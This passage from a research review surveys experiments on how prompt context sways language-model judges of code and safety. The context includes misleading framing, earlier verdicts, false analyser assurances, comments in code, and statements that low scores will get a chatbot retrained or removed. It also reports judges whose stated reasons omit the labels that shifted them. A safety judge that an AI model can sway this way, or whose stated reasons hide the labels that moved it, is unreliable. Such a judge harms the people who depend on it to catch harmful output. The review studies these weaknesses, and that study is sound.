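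Framing was the only influence that pushed all eight models in the expected direction. The statement about keeping development running smoothly had the largest effect and lowered recall on the C and C++ functions by an average of 25.4 points from the neutral level. LLaMA 3.3 caught 10.6% of the vulnerable functions, down from 52.2%. The warning about a breach hardly changed recall. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate a security review with the danger of missing something, whereas the harm from false alarms is a new consideration that favours calling code safe.

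### "Verify" and "identify violations"

The two task wordings come closest, among these experiments, to changing the question itself. Shahriar and colleagues point out that checking whether code follows guidelines and looking for violations are different tasks. They included the pair to see whether the wording would change the verdict on identical code, and it did for every model. The table gives the changes in percentage points on the C and C++ functions when "identify" replaced "verify":

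| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder | +30.4 | +30.4 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +29.7 | +25.7 | +4.0 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +26.0 | +15.3 | +10.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +22.0 | +19.7 | +2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.9 | +23.4 | −6.5 |
| LLaMA 4 | +15.0 | +10.6 | +4.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | +11.5 | +13.8 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +5.6 | +7.6 | −2.0 |

Most of the difference came from "identify", which raised recall by an average of 16.1 points from the neutral level, while "verify" lowered it by 3.5. Discrimination changed much less than recall, and in both directions. Mistral gained 10.7 points, but it flagged more of the benign functions than of the vulnerable ones under both "verify" and "identify".

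Both wordings introduced a second, related question. The instruction mentioned guidelines, but the reply had to state whether the code was vulnerable. A model that checked for guideline violations instead of vulnerabilities would miss flaws mainly in code that follows the guidelines, and raise false alarms mainly on harmless code that breaks them. Nobody sorted the functions by whether they followed the guidelines, so the experiment can't show whether this happened. The word "potential" could also have lowered the threshold for flagging any code.

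The instruction itself changed here, so a model that gave a different verdict was partly doing what the prompt said. In the page-count example, by contrast, the bug report brings in the second question. The result still matters in practice, because a team could easily treat the choice between these phrases as a matter of style, and for Qwen3 Coder it changed the share of vulnerabilities caught by 30 percentage points.

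### More flags, but no better judgement

An explicit earlier verdict had its largest effect on LLaMA 3.3. The model read the same 870 C and C++ functions under each prompt, and the counts below follow from the published rates:

| Earlier verdict in the prompt | Vulnerable functions flagged | Benign functions flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SAFE" | 123 of 435 | 100 of 435 | 28.28% | 22.99% | 5.29 points |
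| None | 227 of 435 | 215 of 435 | 52.18% | 49.43% | 2.75 points |
| "VULNERABLE" | 301 of 435 | 294 of 435 | 69.20% | 67.59% | 1.61 points |

Changing the label from "SAFE" to "VULNERABLE" raised LLaMA 3.3's recall from 28.28% to 69.20%, a gain of 40.92 points. But the false positive rate rose by 44.60 points, from 22.99% to 67.59%, so discrimination (recall minus false positive rate) fell by 3.68 points. The change produced 178 more correct flags and 194 more false alarms, a difference of only 16 functions, which could easily be chance. LLaMA 3.3 flagged much more code but was no better at distinguishing vulnerable functions from safe ones.

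The same pattern held across the study's 48 combinations of model and wording. Shahriar and colleagues compared the change in recall on the C and C++ functions with the change in the false positive rate, and found a correlation of 0.965. Each extra point of recall came with about one extra point in the false positive rate. This is the second effect described at the start of this reference, a change in how readily a judge labels code "faulty".

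Most of the models could barely do the task, which weakens the comparison. LLaMA 3.3 had a discrimination of less than 0.03 under the neutral prompt, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only about 0.10. Misleading context can't lower discrimination much when a judge is already close to guessing. The result would be more convincing with code that the models could judge well under the neutral prompt.

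Some of the extra correct flags were also correct only by luck. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions when told that the author was a security expert, but not under the neutral prompt or when told that the author was a junior developer. It identified the real flaw in two of the nine cases and part of it in two more, but its explanation was clearly wrong in the other five. One of those five functions assumed that certain names in its input were unique and crashed if they were not, but GPT 5.2 reported a memory problem that did not exist. This counts as a success when measuring recall, but a developer reading the report would look for the wrong bug. Shahriar and colleagues saw the same behaviour in every model, although they give counts only for these nine cases.

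Taking an earlier verdict into account can be sensible, because real scanners are right some of the time and a human reviewer would look harder at code that had failed a check. Shahriar and colleagues reply to this objection that looking harder at benign code should not turn up more flaws, yet false alarms rose as much as recall did. This is a good answer if the judge is supposed to examine the code independently. It matters less if the judge is only supposed to combine several sources of evidence, because the models had no way to know that the labels in this experiment were uninformative.

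### Models that moved the other way

Several models flagged code less often when the context suggested it was vulnerable. When the prompt said that an analysis had marked the code VULNERABLE, GPT 5.2 caught 81.1% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions, compared with 90.3% when the label was SAFE. Its false alarm rate was also lower with the VULNERABLE label, at 77.7% compared with 88.5%. Mistral Small 3's recall was 9.4 points lower with the VULNERABLE label than with the SAFE label. But with a milder statement about whether the code had passed its checks, its recall was 21.6 points higher when the prompt said the code had not passed. Shahriar and colleagues could not explain these reversals.

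Context can also change individual verdicts while barely changing the average, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall differed by only 0.7 points between code attributed to a security expert and the same code attributed to a junior developer. But the model flagged 12 of the vulnerable functions only when they were attributed to the junior developer, and another 15 only when they were attributed to the expert.

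The author's reputation also changed recall by an average of 17.0 points for flaws that require following the program's logic, such as a possible division by zero, but by only 8.6 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. This is probably because models are closer to undecided about the first kind.

Of the 144 differences in recall across the three sets of code, 133 were statistically significant. The setting was narrow, though, because each verdict came from a single exchange about a function taken out of its program. The prompt also instructed the models not to write out their reasoning and limited their explanations to ten words. A model that could reason through the code in writing might be less affected by the context, or might only produce longer justifications for the same verdicts.

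### False notes from a code-analysis tool

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to reason step by step about C and C++ functions from PrimeVul before giving a verdict. They varied notes from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. The analyser listed the risky operations in each function, the checks protecting them and the missing protections.

Some of the notes were false. Liu and Gao wrote false assurances that a missing check was present in vulnerable functions, and false alarms that a check was missing or did not protect the operation in the repaired versions. A judge could refute either kind by reading the function. For example, one assurance cited a check on line 12, which contained only `return -1;`. They compared each set of false notes with true notes about the same operations, which isolates the effect of the notes being wrong.

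Deepseek-chat caught 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes but only 64% with false assurances. Contrary to expectation, false alarms lowered the share of repaired functions it wrongly flagged, from 33% with true notes to 21%. The false alarms apparently led the model to look for the check that was supposed to be missing, find it and clear the function.

This pattern doesn't fit a simple change in willingness to flag. Liu and Gao tested that explanation directly by measuring how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

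- assurance shift = share of vulnerable functions called safe with false assurances − share called safe with true notes
- alarm shift = share of repaired functions called vulnerable with false alarms − share called vulnerable with true notes
- asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

If the models followed both kinds of note equally, the asymmetry would be zero. Liu and Gao wrote down their prediction and planned analysis before testing seven more models, and found an average asymmetry of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances significantly lowered recall in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the study's eleven model configurations.

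The models' written answers suggest that this happens because a judge is more likely to check a claim that something is missing than a claim that everything is in order. According to an automatic search for phrases that dispute a note, deepseek-chat challenged 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually recognise a false assurance when asked to check, but it often did not check during a review.

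Part of the difference may arise because it is easier to find a check in the code than to establish that one is missing. Among 57 pairs of functions, deepseek-chat refuted every false alarm for 48 of the repaired versions, but every false assurance for only 36 of the vulnerable ones. The size of the effect also varied across models and sets of functions. False assurances did not mislead qwen-plus on the first set, but lowered its recall by 11 points on a later one. Another model, kimi-k2.6, flagged nearly everything, and neither kind of note changed its judgements much.

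These findings limit the volume-knob account of Shahriar and colleagues without contradicting their data. A note about line 12 gives a judge something specific to check, while the label "VULNERABLE" on a whole function does not. The judges in the two studies also had different opportunities to reason, so either difference could explain the contrast. Question substitution is not the obvious explanation in either study, because a judge that accepts a false assurance seems to be skipping part of the right question.

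Giving deepseek-chat every correct note from the analyser raised its accuracy by only about two percentage points, a gain that could be chance. A team that adds such notes to a prompt therefore risks including false ones for little apparent benefit, at least with functions as short as these.

### Comments and names inside the code

Code can also contain text that has no effect on what the program does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took correct and incorrect solutions to programming-contest problems and added comments, renamed variables or inserted unused functions. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

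Two of the comments make a useful comparison. One just said "correct code". The other, which a language model wrote, gave a false account of what the code was for. The table averages the published results for C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, converted to the measures used here:

| Judge and added comment | Recall | False positive rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no comment | 79.4% | 35.4% | 0.44 |
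| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "correct code" | 62.9% | 18.4% | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, false account of the task | 85.5% | 52.8% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o, no comment | 60.4% | 13.9% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, "correct code" | 48.9% | 7.4% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, false account of the task | 77.2% | 38.6% | 0.39 |

A comment with the words "correct code" made Claude less willing to flag faults, so it missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms, but its ability to tell faulty code from correct code stayed the same. Guessing can't explain why that ability didn't change, because these judges were much better at their task than those in the study by Shahriar and colleagues. The comment made GPT-4o less willing to flag faults and also somewhat worse at telling faulty code from correct code.

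The false description of the task made both judges stricter and worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. It lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct code by 22 to 27 points, depending on the language. Of all the results in these experiments, this one looks most like question substitution. The original task was still in the prompt and the program still solved it, but the program no longer matched the comment, so a judge that compared the code with the comment would reject it.

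Other explanations are possible. A wrong comment is a real defect in a program that other people have to maintain, and it may suggest that the author was careless. Incorrect programs did not match the comment either, so a judge that was simply more suspicious would produce a similar table. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need a false comment that fits an incorrect program. Judges that compare code with comments should become more likely to accept that program.

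Changes that contained no claim about quality also affected the judgements. When Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with random 24-letter strings, Claude caught 69.0% of the incorrect Python programs instead of 80.7%, and accepted more of the correct ones.

In the experiments so far, a judge could respond to context by flagging more code or less, but a judge that has to pick the better of two programs can't. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, used such comparisons for generated code, repairs and tests, adding one cue to the prompt at a time. Several cues raised accuracy when they favoured the right program and lowered it, often by a lot, when they favoured the wrong one. A judge's apparent skill can therefore depend on which program the prompt favours. Zhao and colleagues recommend swapping the order of the programs, which at least exposes a preference for the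 first or the second.

### Earlier scores

Judges often score successive drafts of the same work, and the previous score may still be in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier score affects the next one. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. Another also labelled the text a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from scores below 4.

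The extra lines lowered the average score for seven of the eight judges. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly moved. Even a small drop can push a text below the acceptance mark. Claude's acceptance rate for the same texts fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

Code review was the least affected of the four kinds of task. Its scores fell by an average of 0.05 points, too little to distinguish from zero, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for creative writing, factual answers and summaries. The study included only five code-review texts, so this is weak evidence that judges of code are unaffected.

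It is also unclear whether this is anchoring in the usual sense, where a number pulls a person's estimate towards it. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 without the extra lines and 4.36 with them, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarising task, the size of the earlier score did matter. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the judges may have been responding to the statement that the text had failed before. The researchers did not test high earlier scores, which would help to separate the two explanations.

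Kapetanovic and colleagues found a more worrying result when they gave GPT-4.1 an older classifier's labels for messages from marketing campaigns. People had sorted the messages into three classes according to whether they broke the rules, and the classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 48 of these correctly without the old label, but only 25 when the prompt included it. A second judge is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes, but GPT-4.1 caught about half as many when it saw the old labels.

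For another 219 messages that the older classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers supplied a wrong label instead. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the supplied wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without help.

### The consequences of a verdict

Context can also describe what will happen after the judge answers. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether 1,520 fixed chatbot responses were safe. They added to the judge's instructions that low scores would get the chatbot retrained, that low scores would get it permanently removed, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users.

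All three statements tended to make the judges more lenient, although the researchers had expected the warning about release to make them stricter. The largest effect they highlight was in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judging subtly harmful responses from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. It called 33.1% of the responses unsafe when no consequences were stated and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release.

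The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points for the three judges over two safety collections, HarmBench and WildGuard. The rates they list for each group of responses give lower averages, of about 2.7 points for HarmBench and 0.5 for WildGuard. Of the 72 comparisons in the two collections, 46 showed a shift towards leniency, 16 showed a shift towards strictness and 10 showed no shift.

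The results also don't isolate the effect of the threat to the chatbot. The added text described the judging as part of a safety programme, an audit or a decision about release, and the researchers did not test an equally prominent statement that mentioned no consequences. Threats and rewards may have had similar effects because the judges were responding to the suggestion that the task was important, or simply to a longer instruction.

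The judges already raised few false alarms, so leniency mainly made them miss more harmful responses. On HarmBench, the threat of retraining lowered the share of subtly harmful responses that Qwen2.5-72B flagged from 38.7% to 32.7%. The share of proper, helpful answers it wrongly flagged fell only from 10.0% to 7.3%. The restaurant experiment showed the same imbalance in reverse.

### Whether judges mention what influenced them

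A reader could discount a verdict if the judge reported that an author's name or a warning had affected it. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 pieces of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for words connected with the stated consequences and found none. A word search is a crude test, because a model can refer to the consequences in other terms. Finding none is also a little surprising, because the list included ordinary words such as "production" and "permanently" that might appear by chance in reasoning about harmful requests.

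*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) was a broader test that measured how much invented labels influenced judges and whether the judges admitted it. Six judges chose the better of two answers to a factual question, or the better of two stories, and gave a short reason. The prompt labelled each pair, for example by saying that one piece dated from 1950 and the other from 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and measured how far the judges' preferences moved with them.

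GPT-4o's choices between factual answers shifted by 30 percentage points towards whichever answer had the recent date, and its explanations never mentioned dates. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points, and its explanations didn't mention dates either. Labelling the author as educated or uneducated also had large effects on some judges, while labelling the author's gender had little or no effect.

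Some judges did mention the labels. The dates appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's reasons for choosing between factual answers and 46% of Gemma 3 27B's, but the two judges' choices still shifted by 32 and 37 points. In the story comparisons, their choices shifted by about as much, although the dates appeared in 5% and 0% of their reasons. Labels for the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons about factual answers but had almost no effect on its choices.

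Not every shift was unreasonable. A date can matter to a factual question, because an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. The judges also had to name their choice before giving a brief reason, which left little space to list everything that had mattered. Even so, someone who read only the reasons, instead of swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts, would have missed most of the large effects and suspected an influence of ethnicity that the choices did not show.

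## Experiments that vary how much relevant context the model gets

Several groups have given models the same work with different amounts of relevant material. The models did worse with more material in some of these experiments and better in others. For code, relevant material includes the rest of the file, the tests and the original issue. Adding these to a prompt ought to help, because they are much better evidence of whether the code works than its author's reputation.

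### A short prompt that beat a fuller one

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 pull requests from 65 open-source projects, along with the comments that human reviewers had made on them. Eight models reviewed a sample of 100, and a judge model, GPT-5.2, compared their comments with the human ones. Each model saw every pull request under three prompts, whose lengths are in tokens (words or pieces of words):

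| Prompt | Contents | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Diff only | The changed lines, a summary of the main changes written by a model, and details such as the title and a shortened description | 2,000 tokens |
| With file content | The same, plus code from around the change and, for some projects, a map of how settings reach the code that uses them | 2,200 tokens |
| Full context | The same, plus an outline of the tests | 2,500 tokens |

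The paper's abstract says that the models found 15% to 31% of the human reviewers' issues from the diff alone, although the lowest rate in its results table is 21%. Every model had a lower overall score with the full context than with the diff alone:

| Model | Diff only | With file content | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
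| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Mistral Small | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |

The scores fell by 15% to 36% from the first prompt to the last. Kumar describes the decline as steady in all eight models, but the scores of both Mistral models rose slightly at the last step.

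A model gains points for finding the issues the human reviewers raised and for making comments that match theirs, and loses points for inventing problems or repeating itself. Kumar reports each model's detection rate only for the diff-only prompt, so the lower scores could mean that the models missed more issues, invented more, or raised more points that no human had raised.

Scores fell most where the extra code should have been most useful. Kumar sorted the pull requests by where a reviewer would find the evidence for a problem. For problems that depend on unchanged code nearby, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when the prompt included that code, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 0.20 to 0.10. For problems visible in the changed lines, adding the nearby code hardly changed either model's score.

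### Possible causes of the decline

Kumar attributes the decline to "attention dilution", meaning that a model cannot keep track of the changed lines once unchanged code appears beside them. Kumar reaches this explanation by ruling out two others. He argues that 500 extra tokens are too few for length alone to matter, and that poor selection is not to blame because the software that built the prompts picked out relevant functions by analysing the code's structure. But Kumar did not measure the models' attention, and a tool that extracts complete functions can still extract unhelpful ones.

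The results could also have more ordinary explanations in how the prompts were built. Kumar's specification sets aside 400 to 800 tokens for the surrounding code, yet adding that code lengthened the whole prompt by only 200 tokens. Some of the diff may have been dropped to make room. The diff was already limited to four files, while the median pull request in the collection changed six.

The surrounding code also came from the version before the change, so a model could report a fault that the pull request had already fixed. The instructions asked for four to six issues per pull request, so a comment about the older code would use up one of them, while human reviewers mostly comment on the lines that changed.

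### Scoring a review against human comments

The score measures how well a model agrees with a particular set of human reviewers, who do not write down every problem, so it can differ from how well the model finds faults. GPT-5.2 labelled a comment "plausible" if it was factually correct but matched nothing a human had said. Kumar did not count these comments as invented, but they earned no credit for detection, and a review made up mostly of them lost points. A model that used the extra code to find a real bug the human reviewers had missed would therefore gain nothing.

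The grader, GPT-5.2, was also a model. When 30 of its labels were checked against the written grading rules, 25 matched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then regraded 127 comments that GPT-4o-mini had made on ten pull requests. It agreed with GPT-5.2 on 78.7% of them and also ranked the diff-only prompt first and the full context last. This makes it less likely that the ordering is specific to one grader, but both graders used the same human comments as their standard. No human reviewer took the same test, so it is unknown how many of those comments a second person would have found.

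*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a more complete list of issues. For 200 pull requests, it combined 391 issues from human reviews with 1,114 that came mostly from models, and experienced engineers checked them all. Five models then reviewed the changes, and every prompt included the pull request's title and description. One version of the prompt also included the three pieces of code that a search tool rated most similar to the change.

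The added code made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 found 47.1% of the issues without it and 47.2% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 42.9% both times. The largest change was in Qwen3-Coder, which fell from 27.4% to 24.3%. These results suggest that adding relevant code doesn't always do the damage seen in SWE-PRBench, but they don't show a benefit either. The test could show only a limited benefit, because a reviewer could spot half of the issues from the diff alone. Some of the models had also helped write the list of issues, so it probably favours problems that such models notice easily.

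Zhang and colleagues also let each model work as an agent that chose what to read. Claude's detection rate fell to 10.1%, but 39.9% of its comments matched a listed issue, up from 8.7%. It commented much less, averaging 0.09 comments per piece of changed code instead of 1.72. GPT-5.2's comments became just as rare but not much more accurate. It found 3.0% of the issues, and only 9.9% of its comments matched one.

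### Code that shows the reviewer what to expect

Extra code did help in a study of 1,438 changes written in the Go programming language. Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, asked a model to list every problem it could find. They counted a review as successful if at least one of its comments led to exactly the revision that the developers finally made. The success rate rose from 21.83% with the diff alone to 25.59% when the prompt also contained the whole function around the change and similar code from other files in the same pull request.

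One of their examples shows how the similar code can help. A developer's new function for deleting test data called an outdated version of a programming interface. Given only the diff, the model recommended checking that the data existed before deleting it. When the prompt also included a matching function for creating the data, which used the newer version, the model pointed out the mismatch, as the human reviewer had.

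Sun and colleagues also looked up where the program defined and used each name in the changed lines, but adding this code to the best prompt brought no further improvement. They suggest that context can hide problems a model would otherwise catch. As support, they report that combining the comments made with and without context raised the success rate to 28.00%. But the combined list averaged 7.2 comments, compared with 3.1 for the diff alone, and a longer list is more likely to include the right comment. Combining two runs of the same prompt might also have raised the rate.

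### Issue and pull request descriptions

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice*, directly compared descriptions with surrounding code. Their collection, ContextCRBench, has 67,910 entries from 90 projects, and they tested eight models from 2023 to early 2025 on 1,080 of those entries. The models had to decide whether a change was good enough, find the line that needed a comment, and write the comment.

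For the first task, Hu and colleagues report large gains from adding issue and pull request descriptions. With only the diff, the four closed models' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 36.1. Adding the code from before and after the change raised it to 51.8, and adding the descriptions instead raised it to 64.4.

The results look much less favourable when measured by accuracy. Half of the changes were labelled "merged" and half "unmerged", so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The closed models' average accuracy was 28.2% with the diff alone, 42.2% with surrounding code and 50.5% with both descriptions, which is about the same as guessing. A judge that always gave the positive verdict would get an F1 score of 66.7 on this test, higher than the closed models' average with descriptions.

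With equal numbers of each label, discrimination is twice the accuracy minus 1. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 24.1% with the diffs alone to 51.1% with the descriptions added, so its discrimination went from −0.52 to 0.02. Reversing all its diff-only verdicts would have given an accuracy of 76%, so something in the diffs was evidently related to the labels, but GPT-4o interpreted it backwards. With the descriptions, its published scores imply that about 88% of the changes received one of the two verdicts. The descriptions seem to have removed a systematic error without enabling GPT-4o to tell the two groups apart.

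The second task gives better evidence that descriptions help, though the effect is small. The table shows how often a model's first choice was the line on which a human had commented:

| Material in the prompt | Four closed models | Four open models |
|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 16.4% | 20.1% |
| Diff and issue | 18.9% | 19.8% |
| Diff, issue and pull request description | 18.5% | 19.6% |
| Diff and code before and after | 16.0% | 18.7% |
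| All of these | 17.4% | 18.5% |

The issue text helped the closed models and slightly hurt the open ones. Both groups did better with the issue text than with the surrounding code, and the closed models did worse with all the context than with the issue text alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that longer prompts distract the open models.

On the third task, the two descriptions increased the overlap between the models' words and the human reviewers' words by 5.7% for the closed models and 8.5% for the open ones. Some of that gain could come from the models repeating terms that the reviewers had also read in the description.

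### Complete task descriptions

The benefit of a description was clearer when it fully specified a small program. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge 492 AI-written solutions to HumanEval exercises, 234 of which passed all their unit tests. The models judged each solution with and without the exercise's description, and were also asked to correct any code they rejected.

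GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with the tests 68.5% of the time with the description, and Gemini's agreed 63.9% of the time. Without it, Gemini's accuracy fell to 55.6%, only slightly above guessing, and GPT-4o's also fell. The suggested corrections were also less likely to break correct programs when the models had the description. Gemini's broke about 24% of them without it and 13.5% with it.

This gain arises because a judge that sees a function without its specification has to guess what the function is for. It may be able to tell that the code sorts a list, but not whether the list should be in ascending or descending order.

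Cihan and colleagues also tested the models on 164 correct reference solutions. Even with the description, GPT-4o accepted only 42% of them and Gemini 67%. Jin and Chen saw the same excessive rejection in their requirement studies, where asking for a fix made it worse. The prompt used by Cihan and colleagues also asked for a fix.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether a bug description misleads a judge. It shows that a judge needs to know what the code is for. But as in Jin and Chen's test sets, every faulty solution failed the task in its own description, so the result cannot separate the code's correctness from its fit with the description.

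### Judges that know who is asking

The right answer to some questions depends on who is asking. Coffee may be fine for most people but a bad idea for someone with high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) took 1,881 such questions and generated up to ten follow-up questions and answers about each user's circumstances. Judges then chose the better of two chatbot responses, with or without seeing those details.

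When only the judges received the details and the responses stayed the same, agreement among five model judges rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, depending on which chatbots they were comparing. In one comparison, it rose from 68.0% to 78.3%. Agreement among three human evaluators rose by 3 to 5 points on a much smaller sample, but this increase was not statistically significant.

The details also changed which chatbot the model judges preferred. Without the details, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. When they judged the same responses with the details, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%. The human evaluators preferred Gemini both times, by 49% to 40% without the details and by 51% to 41% with them.

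Malaviya and colleagues think the model judges may have checked the responses against each stated detail. Judges that check the same details will agree more often, even if those details leave out something that matters. Checking details may be a good way to judge responses to a question about coffee, because a useful response has to suit the user. But the study did not measure correctness, and the judges would also agree more if all five made the same mistake.

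### When the model writes the fix

Researchers can test a program repair by running the code, so repair experiments don't have to compare one reviewer's opinion with another's. In *The Fact Selection Problem in LLM-Based Program Repair*, Parasaram, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, to repair faulty Python functions from real projects. They built more than 19,000 prompts for 314 bugs, using every available combination of seven "facts", such as the error message, the failing test, the GitHub issue and the values of variables when the program failed.

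A bug in pandas, a library for data analysis, shows how extra facts can get in the way. A function for reading files used the computer's default text encoding when it should have used one called UTF-8. GPT-3.5 made 15 attempts with each prompt:

| Material in the prompt | Attempts that passed the tests | Attempts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| The function alone | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| The function and every available fact | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
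| The function, the issue and the variables' values | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The issue explained the cause, and the rest of the material apparently drew the model away from it.

Across 157 bugs, each fact let the models fix at least one bug they could not fix without it. But when Parasaram and colleagues took the best combination of facts for each bug, success peaked at three facts for GPT-3.5 and four for Llama, then fell.

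That peak is partly a product of the method. There are 35 ways to choose three facts from seven, 35 ways to choose four, and only one way to choose all seven. The best of 35 noisy results will usually beat a single result even if the number of facts makes no difference. The average over all combinations does not have this problem, and it also declined. GPT-3.5's average levelled off between two and five facts before falling, while Llama's rose until four facts before falling.

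Given all the facts, GPT-3.5 produced at least one patch that passed the tests for 72 of the other 157 bugs. With the smaller combination of facts that had worked best on the first set of bugs, it did so for 77. The total rose to 88 when a separate program chose the facts for each bug.

Newer agents may cope better with surplus information. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) removed one kind of information at a time from 65 detailed bug reports, then ran agents based on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. No removal significantly improved the agents' success. Removing the reporter's suggested fix reduced the odds of success by 35%, and removing both the suggestion and any clues to the bug's location reduced them by 58%. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug and the expected behaviour had no significant effect.

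A suggested fix is also the part of a report that could most easily mislead a judge, as with the user who proposed adding one to the page count. If the suggestion is bad, an agent can find that out by running the code and then try something else, but a judge that only reads the code can't.

### Past work, chosen well or badly

*SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also written SWE-ContextBench, tested whether records of earlier work help an agent with a related bug. The benchmark has 1,100 earlier tasks and 376 related ones. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 99 of the related tasks under five conditions. In four of these, it used either full records of past attempts, which averaged about 25,600 tokens, or only their closing summaries, which averaged 217 tokens. The researchers either supplied the relevant record or summary or had the agent search the whole collection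 for it.

| Past work available | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 of 99 | 26.26% |
| Full records, chosen by the agent | 26 of 99 | 26.26% |
| Full record, chosen by the researchers | 27 of 99 | 27.27% |
| Summaries, chosen by the agent | 22 of 99 | 22.22% |
| Summary, chosen by the researchers | 34 of 99 | 34.34% |

The agent solved eight more tasks when given the right summary, but only one more when given the full record of the same attempt. When the agent did its own searching, it found the relevant record for 18% of the tasks and the relevant summary for 36%. The summaries it chose may therefore have done some harm, though a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

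Across the full set of 376 tasks, all five agents that Zhu and colleagues tested also solved more with a well-chosen summary. The gains ranged from 1.1 percentage points for GLM-5 to 5.3 for Qwen3.5-plus.

The researchers chose the summaries using known links between issues, which an ordinary user would lack. For at least 113 of the 376 tasks, a single pull request had resolved both the earlier issue and the new one, so the summary could describe an attempt at the same change the agent needed to make.

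### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in what the added material says, who selected it and how the researchers scored the result:

| Study | Material added | Does it say what the right result is? | Who or what selected it | Standard for the score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Surrounding code and tests | Mostly not | Fixed rules | Human comments | Worse |
| Zhang and colleagues | Similar code | Rarely | Search tool | Checked list of issues | Almost none |
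| Sun and colleagues | Whole function and similar code | Sometimes, by example | Fixed rules and search tool | Developers' final revision | Better |
| Hu and colleagues | Issue and pull request text | In part | Links made by developers | Merge label or human comments | Mixed |
| Cihan and colleagues | Full specification | Yes | Came with the exercise | Unit tests | Better |
| Malaviya and colleagues | User's circumstances | Yes | Models | Agreement among judges | More agreement |
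| Parasaram and colleagues | Facts about a bug | Some do | Every combination tried | Unit tests | Better, then worse |
| Zhu and colleagues | Past work | Sometimes, if the fix is shared | Researchers or the agent | Unit tests | Better when researchers chose a summary |

The content of the added context best explains the results. Judging improved most clearly when the context supplied part of the standard that the judge had to apply. Cihan's judges did not know what the program should do without the specification, and Malaviya's judges had to make up the user's circumstances when none were given. Code from elsewhere in the project seldom supplies a standard, although it did when a matching function showed which version of an interface to use. The open models in Hu's study are an exception, because the issue text explained the purpose of the change but did not help them find the right line.

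The choice of context clearly matters in repair, since Zhu and colleagues kept the agent and tasks the same and the result still depended on who chose the summary. But how context was selected does not explain why the review studies disagree. Kumar and Sun both used automatic rules to find related code, yet one found a loss and the other a gain. Sun's prompts used the code after the change and Kumar's used the code before it, which might explain some of the difference. When Hu and colleagues tried each version separately, however, neither much changed how often the closed models picked the right line.

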